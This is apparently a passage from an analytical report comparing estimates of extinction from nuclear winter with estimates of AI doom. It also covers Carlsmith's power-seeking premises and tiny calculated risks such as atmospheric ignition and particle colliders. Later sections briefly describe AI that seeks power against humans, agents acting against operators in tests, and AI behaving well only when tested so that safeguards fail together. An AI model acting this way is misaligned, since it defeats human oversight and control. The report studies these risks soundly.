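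Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and colleagues proposed in 1983 that fires after a war between the superpowers could darken and freeze much of the planet. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". According to Ross, Teller argued that there were too many unknowns to tell whether the climate would cool, but didn't directly deny that it might. Further studies in the 1980s predicted a less extreme freeze, and interest faded after the Cold War.

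In 2007 Alan Robock, Brian Toon and other scientists returned to the question with modern climate models. Robock and colleagues simulated a war between the US and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their simulation, the Earth's surface cooled by 7–8°C on average, making it at least as cold as in the depths of the last ice age. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the simulation with a more detailed model and again found summer temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Both studies tested how the climate would respond to 150 million tonnes of soot. They assumed that a war would put that much into the upper atmosphere, so their agreement isn't evidence that it would.

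In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, studied that earlier step by simulating the fires from a war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot would stay too low to have much effect on the climate. Toon's results imply about 68 times as much soot in the stratosphere per unit of explosive power as Reisner's.

Robock and colleagues complained that nobody outside Los Alamos could easily get the data and code to check Reisner's result, and ALLFED says that his model can't reproduce real firestorms. Reisner and colleagues think that Robock's group makes overly pessimistic assumptions. But the Los Alamos team was more pessimistic than its critics about how much soot fires produce. It treated all the carbon in the burned fuel as soot, whereas ALLFED's co-founder David Denkenberger has assumed that only about 2% of the material that burns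 turns into soot.

Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement, because there is less reason to build weapons for a first strike if even a successful one would starve the country that launched it. But many of the university scientists hope their work will discourage a first strike, so they have a stake in the answer too. These interests might make us trust both groups a little less, but they aren't evidence about how much soot a burning city produces.

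The National Academies mostly avoided taking sides. Their committee did no modelling of its own and listed open questions, including how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would wash out. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed. A 2026 review found that estimates still ranged from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

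The assumption about soot can affect the estimated cooling more than the number of weapons does. In the model behind the 0.0991% estimate, a quarter of wars with at least 100 detonations cooled the Earth by more than 0.66°C. Counting only wars with at least 1,000 detonations raised that threshold to 1.24°C. Assuming that cities would produce between a tenth and all of the soot that Toon's group predicted raised it to 3°C.

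### Severe cooling

Researchers largely agree that the Earth would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the stratosphere. In simulations, the cooling begins within weeks, peaks two or three years after the war, and affects both hemispheres. The National Academies call knowledge of the climate system "relatively robust" compared with knowledge of the rest of the chain. Measurements of the cooling after volcanic eruptions inform this knowledge, since eruptions also put particles that block sunlight into the stratosphere.

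A small number of researchers produced most of the simulations, and many later studies reuse their data. The Academies recommend that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists have long done for global warming, but nobody has yet done this for nuclear winter. The cooling may also level off as the amount of soot increases, because once the smoke blocks most of the sunlight, adding more makes less difference.

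### Crop failure and famine

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined the climate simulations with models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the US and Russia. They assumed that all international food trade would stop and that people would adapt only in limited ways. Farmers in their model don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and people eat all the stored food in the first year.

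Morgan Rivers and colleagues made much more hopeful assumptions in 2024. In their model, trade continues and countries adapt quickly and on a large scale, for example by moving crops to warmer places and growing seaweed. They concluded that the world could prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths.

In Xia's figures, the amount of soot that would leave the world short of food depends heavily on trade. If people shared food equally across the world, ate the crops they now feed to animals and wasted nothing at home, everyone would have enough, at about 1,900 calories a day, with up to roughly 84 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. Without international trade, the world would fall short at about 10 million tonnes, even if people ate the animal feed and wasted nothing. At 150 million tonnes, equal sharing would give each person only 1,080 calories a day, slightly less than a body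 uses at rest.

Both studies describe scenarios rather than forecast what people would do. Xia and colleagues describe what happens if countries close their borders and carry on farming much as before, which seems too pessimistic for a famine lasting years. Rivers and colleagues describe what is possible if governments cooperate, which they may not do after fighting a nuclear war. During the rice crisis of 2007–2008, countries restricted exports to protect their own supplies, although the shortage was tiny by comparison. ALLFED says that a 1% fall in food output raises prices by around 7%, so poor people could go hungry long before the world ran out of food. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could also cause failures in water, power and finance, which would make rapid adaptation harder.

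Crop yields in a nuclear winter are also uncertain, because researchers haven't calibrated their crop models for such dim light. Trials in growth chambers were under way in early 2026, but they will give only a first indication.

### From famine to extinction

Even Xia's worst case leaves more than a billion people alive. For humanity to die out, the famine and everything that came with it would have to kill everyone, even in the countries best able to feed themselves. In Xia's simulation of the largest war, Australia's output of major crops and sea fish in the second year is 24% higher than normal. Unequal sharing of food would cost a huge number of lives but make extinction less likely. Everyone might eventually starve on an equal share of 1,080 calories a day, but if some countries kept their food, their people would survive.

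Luke Oman, one of Robock's co-authors on the 2007 simulations, guessed that a war producing the full 150 million tonnes of soot would have a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of causing human extinction. Toon sounds less certain that people would survive. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford University, says estimates of deaths "range from none to Earth's population". It compares a nuclear war's effects with those of the asteroid that wiped out about 75% of known species 66 million years ago. But it also says the asteroid's effects were more extreme, and our small mammal ancestors survived them without farms or fishing boats.

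### Published estimates of nuclear extinction

The best-known estimates cover slightly different outcomes, which explains some of the differences between them but not most.

| Estimate | Outcome | Chance | 1 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 100 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse within 100 years | 0.005% | 20,000 |
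| Online forum analysis, 2024 | Extinction, at its yearly rate for 100 years | 0.00000006% | 1.7 billion |

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom got their 1% from an informal survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The same people gave a median of 10% for nuclear war killing at least a billion people by 2100. These medians suggest that about one in ten wars on that scale would kill everyone, a thousand times the top of Oman's range. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 0.005% is also a judgement. Like Ord's 0.1%, it includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

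The forum analysis is the easiest of the four to check because it sets out its arithmetic. The author multiplied a 1.31% yearly chance of a nuclear detonation in war by a 4.22% chance that a detonation leads to a global food shortage, and then by a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage leads to extinction:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year

The author then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this estimate and a much lower one, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, based on the death tolls of past wars. The result was 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year.

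The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part. It comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this gives the chance of extinction in a typical year, but the calculation should use the chance in a year when the world can't feed itself. The author replied that humans normally produce much more food than they need, so a food shortage would put us in roughly the position of a typical mammal species. This reply isn't very convincing, because a typical species doesn't lose a large part of its food supply within a year or two.

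Using the top of Oman's range instead and leaving out the estimate from past wars gives about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or 1 in 180,000 over a century. That is more than 9,000 times the author's figure, even though the chances of war and food shortage are the same, and it is within a factor of ten of Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate.

Another commenter thought nobody could justify so much confidence about something so hard to model. The author answered that the one-in-a-million figure was already meant to allow for unknown dangers and would otherwise have been far lower.

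A more sympathetic commenter agreed that nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone directly and that Ord's estimate was too high, but thought the analysis missed most of the existential risk. For example, a nuclear war could lead governments to release biological weapons, or leave a dictatorship in control of the most advanced AI. The author thought the chance of war leading to a permanent AI dictatorship might be below 1 in 100 million this century, but offered little evidence for that number. If the commenter is right, the chance of extinction from nuclear winter could be tiny while the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is much larger.

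### Two worked examples

The two chains below use round numbers to show how differences at each link add up. Neither is a forecast.

| Link | Higher chain | Lower chain |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war this century | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A large exchange, given a war | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Enough soot for severe cooling, given a large exchange | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Chance of nuclear winter** | **4.5%** | **0.1%** |
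| Famine that ends in extinction, given a nuclear winter | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| **Chance of extinction** | **0.09%** | **0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million** |

Most of these inputs are easy to defend. A 30% chance of war is within 80,000 Hours' range of 20–50%, and 10% lies between the century figures for Williams's superforecasters and experts, although those count only wars that kill at least 10 million people. The chances of a large exchange are close to the Metaculus forecasts for more than 100 and more than 1,000 detonations. For soot, 0.5 and 0.1 are both moderate, since someone might choose a number close to 1 if they trust Robock's group or close to 0 if they trust the Los Alamos team. For extinction, 0.0001 is the top of Oman's range. The 0.02 is much harder to support, but it is still lower than the one in ten suggested by Sandberg and Bostrom's survey.

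The chains' probabilities differ by a factor of 45 for nuclear winter and 9,000 for extinction. They differ by at most a factor of five on each step up to nuclear winter, but by a factor of 200 on the step from nuclear winter to extinction, which has the least evidence behind it.

Someone who thinks the two chains are equally likely to be right should take the ordinary average of their results, which gives a 0.045% chance of extinction. This is almost exactly half the higher figure, because the lower one is too small to affect it. The geometric mean, which the forum analysis used, gives 0.00095%. Two people who accept both chains could therefore disagree by a factor of 47 because they averaged them differently.

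The chains also leave out other routes to extinction, such as biological weapons or any further disaster that a nuclear war might set off, so a full estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war would be somewhat higher.

### How firm the reference point is

The chance of nuclear winter this century is a rough but usable reference point. Fairly ordinary assumptions put it between about 0.1% and 5%, or lower if the Los Alamos team is right about soot. The chance that nuclear winter ends humanity is much less useful, because assumptions that seem reasonable give estimates from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

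Suppose someone's p(doom) for this century is 10%. On the higher chain of estimates, AI doom is then about twice as likely as nuclear winter and 110 times as likely as extinction from nuclear winter. On the lower chain, it is a million times as likely as extinction from nuclear winter.

Better science may narrow the range a little. The United Nations has set up a panel of 21 experts to study the effects of nuclear war, and the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027. Its task covers the climate, farming, public health and the world economy, which are the middle links of the chain, but not the likelihood of a war.

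The panel may also face the old accusation of mixing science with politics. Ireland and New Zealand sponsored the resolution that created it, and Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, praised both as "tireless advocates for the cause of nuclear disarmament". According to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, the panel's deputy chair, an atomic bomb survivor named Tomonaga, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that "a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", which is a much stronger conclusion than existing research supports.

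Even fully resolving the questions about soot would leave most of the uncertainty. If everyone agreed that a large exchange had a 30% chance of causing severe cooling, the higher chain would still give a probability of extinction 1,800 times that of the lower chain (0.054% versus 0.00003%).

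## Estimates of AI doom built step by step

An estimate of AI doom can be built like the nuclear chain, by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying them. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so authors choose both the steps and the probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals might try to take it from humans and keep it.

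| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
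| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was fairly hopeful that the fifth premise was false, because $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and might frighten governments into acting. But he thought that a world that had already failed to prevent that much damage would be in serious trouble.

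Joe Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact numbers. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that his result ranged from about 0.1% with low inputs to 40% with high ones, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the first five premises to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% gives 10%.

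The first two premises now look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites an April 2026 forecast with a median of 2032 for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans, which is a higher bar than Carlsmith's. Even if both premises were certain, Carlsmith's other estimates would give only 9.9%. Anyone who gets a much higher answer from this chain must also be more pessimistic about controlling AI than he was in 2021.

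A more recent chain is behind the 2.6% estimate quoted near the start of this report, which comes from a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out its five stages. The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training would keep them from being dangerous, and a 70% chance that better methods would work if ordinary training didn't. If those fail, there is a 60% chance that near-misses lead humanity to shut the systems down, and finally a 20% chance that they couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Doom needs all five protections to fail:

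0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Carlsmith's 2021 numbers give a 9.9% risk if people can build powerful AI and want to, while Bentham's Bulldog puts the risk at 2.9% once superintelligent agents exist. The newer estimate is lower because Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about control, even though he is more confident that the technology will arrive and sets no deadline for it.

### From 37.5% to 3.38% to 17.42%

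In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student, worked through eleven reasons from the podcast *Doom Debates* why AI might not destroy humanity. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) gives a 15% chance that AI able to outperform humans at all significant cognitive tasks won't arrive by 2040, a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, and a 20% chance that people can find a way to align superintelligent AI with its creators' wishes. Robins gave no separate number for two of the reasons, one because it repeated another and one because he thought it counted equally against both sides.

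If doom required the other nine claims all to be false, Robins's numbers would give 3.7%. He used a flowchart instead and got 30.63%, about eight times as high. The difference seems to come mostly from the claim that the world will be at peace once people have solved alignment. Robins gave this only 80%, so he thought things could also go badly after alignment succeeded, a possibility that a single chain of conditions leaves out.

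After reading an Anthropic paper on AI agents that acted against their operators' wishes in tests, Robins soon cut the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. This raised his result to about 37.5%. That still seemed far too high to him, and he multiplied it by three factors to get 3.38%. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (Shapira), the podcast's host challenged all three factors, and Robins weakened them during the recording. He revised the estimate again a year later.

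| | June 2025 | After the debate | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the eleven claims | 37.5% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Past predictions of doom have failed | × 0.75 | × 0.8 | dropped |
| Superforecasters think the risk is tiny | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | 60% weight in an average |
| AI developers and officials seem unworried | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | dropped |
| **Final estimate** | **3.38%** | **8%** | **17.42%** |

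Robins called the three multipliers Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of seeing some evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A factor of 0.2 therefore means that superforecasters would be five times as likely to give such low estimates in a world without AI doom as in one with it. A Bayes factor should multiply the odds, but Robins multiplied the probability. A 37.5% chance is odds of 0.6 to 1, which the three factors reduce to 0.054 to 1, or 5.1%. As a reader pointed out, Robins's method could also never give more than 9%, even for someone certain of doom after considering the eleven claims, because the three factors multiply to 0.09.

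The evidence behind the factors was fairly weak. Shapira objected to the first factor because people living two years before an extinction could also say that humanity had never gone extinct. Robins agreed that it wasn't a proper Bayes factor. The failed predictions are some evidence of how reliable prophets of doom are, but most of those prophets knew much less about their subject than AI researchers know about AI.

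The superforecasters' figure of 0.12% came from a 2023 study. Another reader noted that the study deliberately recruited forecasters sceptical about AI risk, so they weren't a fair sample. The study also counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which is narrower than what many people mean by doom. Robins argued that AI developers wouldn't keep building something they expected to kill their own children. Their continued work is some evidence that the risk is low, but they might feel unable to leave a race, or they might be wrong.

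His 2026 estimate was five times as high, mostly because he had changed the method. Applying the old factors to the new 42.22% would have given 3.8%, hardly more than before. He dropped the first factor because the warnings about AI came from leading scientists in the field. He dropped the third because developers were no longer quiet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow development.

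For the superforecasters, he took their latest median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and averaged it with his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins admitted that the 60% weight he gave the superforecasters was largely arbitrary. His use of an ordinary average affects the result even more. The superforecasters' estimate made almost no difference, since the answer would still have been 16.9% if they had said zero. A geometric average with the same weights gives about 4%, close to his starting figure.

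### When "this number seems too high" is evidence

Before doing these calculations, Robins thought his p(doom) was between 1% and 5%. In the debate, Shapira asked him to forget the mathematics and give his gut feeling, which was 3%. Robins saw why this looked like motivated reasoning, but said his intuition came from having already thought along the lines of the three factors.

He may have been right. A feeling that a result is too high can come from knowledge that the chain leaves out, and the feeling is good evidence if the person can say what that knowledge is. Carlsmith had two such reasons for doubt. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discussed AI with had chosen to work on it because they were already worried. He tried to allow for both when he chose probabilities for the premises.

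The feeling is much less useful if the size of the correction depends on the answer it is correcting. One check is to apply the same correction to a different answer. If the eleven claims had given Robins 3%, his factors would have reduced it to 0.27%. The factors were a real correction if he would have published 0.27%, but only a way of getting back to his starting point if he would have left them out because 3% already seemed about right. One of his readers suspected that he might have chosen different factors if the first result had been different. His gut feeling also barely moved during the debate, ending at about 5% although his revised factors now gave 8%.

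People can also feel that a number is too low. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft thought that 95% confidence in no catastrophe by 2070 was so extreme that the method must be flawed. Carlsmith replied that most specific predictions deserve a low probability, including some that come true, so a low answer isn't by itself a sign of error. The same commenter had noticed people start with estimates such as 25% or 70%, worry about looking like crackpots, and then find reasons to say 1–10%. If so, some published estimates are anchored to what sounds respectable.

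### Do long chains understate the risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". In a well-known example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, or about a 2% chance of clearing them all. Trump won, and clearing the early hurdles had made the later ones much easier.

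The main danger is that people don't revise their estimates enough as they go down the list of steps. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control, and doom takes five steps, each with a 20% chance if control is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard. Each step considered separately has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five gives 3%, but the right answer is 16%. Each step that happens makes it more likely that control is hard, so the probabilities should rise from 50% for the first step to 68%, 76%, 79% and 80% for the next four.

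Bentham's Bulldog says he conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. But he gives better alignment methods the same 70% chance of working as ordinary training, even though they matter only in worlds where ordinary training has failed and the problem is presumably harder. If the chance of better methods working were 40% and the chance of a shutdown 30%, his estimate would be 9% instead of 2.6%.

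People also tend to avoid giving very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the estimate of doom. But dividing the problem differently can raise it just as easily. The reply to Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and picks 99% for every year because it sounds reasonable. Those answers imply a 63% chance of doom over the century.

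A chain also describes only one route to doom. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) distinguishes five ways AI could lead to the death of everyone or almost everyone. States, other institutions, individuals or AI itself could cause the deaths deliberately, or the deaths could be unintended. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 23%. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from other routes at about 8%, three times the result of his chain. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound, but he left out misuse by humans and would have added only a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that didn't fit his premises.

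On the other hand, a story with no explicit steps can seem far too likely. People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy. They can easily imagine "AI escapes, builds a weapon and kills everyone" as a single event, even though each part could fail. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft said that good forecasters of world events break questions down because people tend to overestimate the chance of something dramatic happening. The longest chain the commenter, also a forecaster, could remember using had four steps.

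*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They estimated the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone builds AGI, and also the overall probability. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least partly expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The step-by-step estimates were lower, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. The gap might be larger if different people answered the two kinds of question, because people who had just thought about the steps may have tried to make their overall answer consistent with them.

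The essay's headline figure is much lower, at 1.6%. This is the geometric mean of estimates from 5,000 simulated forecasters, each created by picking an answer to each question at random from the 42 responses. One very low answer makes a chain's whole product tiny, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it, so more than half of the simulated estimates were below 3%. The ordinary average, still about 18.7%, is a better summary of the risk than the geometric mean, for the same reason as with the two nuclear chains. The random mixing also breaks up the views of people who were consistently pessimistic.

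An estimate built from a long chain of steps can be far too low if its author forgets that the steps are connected. Combining the steps into one question doesn't solve this, because it hides where people disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses Bayesian networks, which show explicitly how one event changes the probability of another. Someone still has to supply the probabilities for these networks, and experts find it hard to give reliable ones.

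### The nuclear and AI chains side by side

The table below compares Carlsmith's 2021 estimates with the two illustrative nuclear chains from the previous section. The nuclear figures cover a century, while his cover the period to 2070.

| Link | Extinction from nuclear winter | AI doom |
|---|---|---|
| The means exist | Certain | 65% |
| Something sets off the danger | War: 10–30% | Strong incentives to build AI that is hard to control: 32% |
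| It becomes very large | Large exchange: 10–30% | Over $1 trillion of damage: 65% |
| It affects the whole world | Severe cooling: 10–50% | Humanity loses power: 40% |
| The effect is final | Famine kills everyone: 0.01–2% | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe: 95% |

Without the last row, the higher nuclear chain gives 4.5% and Carlsmith's gives 5.4%. Including it lowers them to 0.09% and 5.1%. Almost all of this difference comes from the final link, and much of it arises because the chains define the final outcome differently. Only the nuclear chain has to end in extinction. A comparison of extinction risks would need another link in the AI chain for the chance that AI kills everyone after taking control. If that chance were 10%, the AI estimate would be about 0.5%.

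The evidence for each step also differs between nuclear winter and AI doom. Scientists can measure much of the physics of nuclear winter, and 81 years without a nuclear attack are some evidence about how likely a nuclear war is. For AI, researchers can test how today's systems behave, but they have no record of how often systems more capable than humans seek power or how often humans stop them.

Jackson and colleagues explain why methods from the nuclear power industry are hard to apply to AI. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of a serious reactor accident by breaking it down into failures of particular parts and safety systems. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail. A general-purpose AI system can do many things in many settings, so nobody can come close to listing all the ways it might fail.

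An AI system might also act against the people trying to control it. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". Similarly, switching to hardier crops after a nuclear war doesn't make the soot block more sunlight. But an AI system that wanted to stay in use might behave well whenever it expected a test. This kind of behavior could make safeguards more likely to fail together. Three safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing would all fail one time in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if a system able to get past one could always get past the others.

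This doesn't show that AI doom is likely, since it matters only if someone builds a system with such goals and the ability to pursue them. Nuclear war also involves intelligent adversaries, but they do their damage at the start of the chain and can't control how the climate responds. People can also respond to AI failures. Carlsmith noted that reactor accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power, and expected early AI disasters to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements.

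For these reasons, a probability from the nuclear chain is very weak evidence about the AI one. The chance of extinction from nuclear winter is low mainly because some people would probably still be able to grow food, which has no bearing on whether humans could keep control of AI. Someone who thinks AI doom must be as unlikely as nuclear extinction, at around 0.01%, should be able to say which step in the AI chain is so unlikely. If the fifth of Carlsmith's premises accounted for the whole difference, its probability would have to be about 0.08% instead of 40%.

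## Tiny calculated risks and the chance that the calculation is wrong

Estimates for nuclear winter and AI doom depend on judgement at almost every step. Physicists have occasionally calculated much smaller probabilities for man-made catastrophes from the laws of nature and astronomical data. Before one particle collider opened, for example, they calculated that its chance of destroying the universe as we know it was at most 2 in 10³⁶ (a 1 followed by 36 zeros).

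A number like this holds only if the argument behind it is correct, and the chance of a mistake in a long argument is far greater than 2 in 10³⁶. So although the number looks like a much firmer reference point than nuclear war, it may not be one.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project. Bethe recalled that in 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists what a nuclear explosion would do to the air around it. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into carbon and oxygen, which releases energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough to start this reaction, the reaction might heat the air next to it and spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the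 idea seriously enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 report. Very hot air loses energy as radiation, and they calculated that it would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the fire would go out. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided. Even so, they mentioned a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, though they gave no probability of catastrophe. They wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

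### The "three in a million" figure

The number usually attached to this story comes from a 1959 feature by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, the number was the highest risk Compton would accept. He said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been "more than approximately three in one million", and calculation supposedly "proved the figures slightly less".

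In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced Compton's figure. The 1946 report has no estimate of the risk and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

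It isn't certain that Compton said it. Bethe argued that Buck, who had no scientific training, completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many quotations in Buck's article match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected the article. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since Compton died only three years after it appeared.

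The only evidence that Compton named this threshold is one magazine article, and the claim that a calculation came out just below it is almost certainly false. Later writers have also misreported the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called on AI companies to follow Compton's example. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* describes a paper by Tegmark and three students, who wanted companies building superintelligent AI to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that humans will lose control of it. The article relies on a Guardian report and repeats the garbled figure. Tegmark said it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about their systems and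 that they "have to calculate the percentage." PC Gamer gives his own figure as 90%, which is 300,000 times Compton's supposed threshold.

The historical comparison is weaker than it sounds. The bomb's designers had no percentage, but they had a physical reason why the fire would go out, which was better. Nobody has a comparable reason to think superintelligent AI would stay under control. A company asked for its Compton constant would have to multiply uncertain judgements, much as Carlsmith did, or measure how well people can oversee today's systems and guess how far the results apply to superintelligent AI.

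Publishing a number could still be useful if a company also published its assumptions, because outsiders could then look for mistakes. Companies do not yet do this. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, found that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. No company scored higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

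### Particle colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them but accidentally started a new scare by mentioning strangelets. A strangelet is a hypothetical speck of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary matter. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, until the Earth had become a dense ball about 100 metres across.

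Brookhaven asked a committee that included Wilczek to investigate. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics ruled out every scenario. They also put upper limits on the risk using cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years.

The smallest limit is for vacuum decay, in which a violent collision shifts empty space into a more stable state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now, and none caused vacuum decay. The RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing that number by the 10⁴⁷ past collisions gives the limit of 2 in 10³⁶.

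The limits for strangelets are much weaker. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying it. But a strangelet created on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before doing any damage, while one created in a collider could be almost at rest. The Moon's survival gives an upper limit on the risk over ten years that ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on the assumptions. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used the rate at which stars explode to get a limit of 1 in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that odd enough assumptions about strangelets would invalidate both approaches, though they thought the theoretical arguments were convincing on their own.

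Kent was less worried about the physics than about how physicists interpreted these numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run the RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 1 in 50 million for each ten-year run adds up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed this after Kent objected, but by then the US government had authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the original version.

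These numbers are also upper limits rather than best estimates. If the best upper limit on a disaster's probability is 1 in 50 million, the true probability may be zero. Someone who says AI doom is "a million times likelier than a collider disaster" is treating the upper limit as the physicists' best estimate.

### What a calculated probability leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that scientists who calculate a tiny risk have really calculated what the risk would be if their argument were sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is then:

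P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

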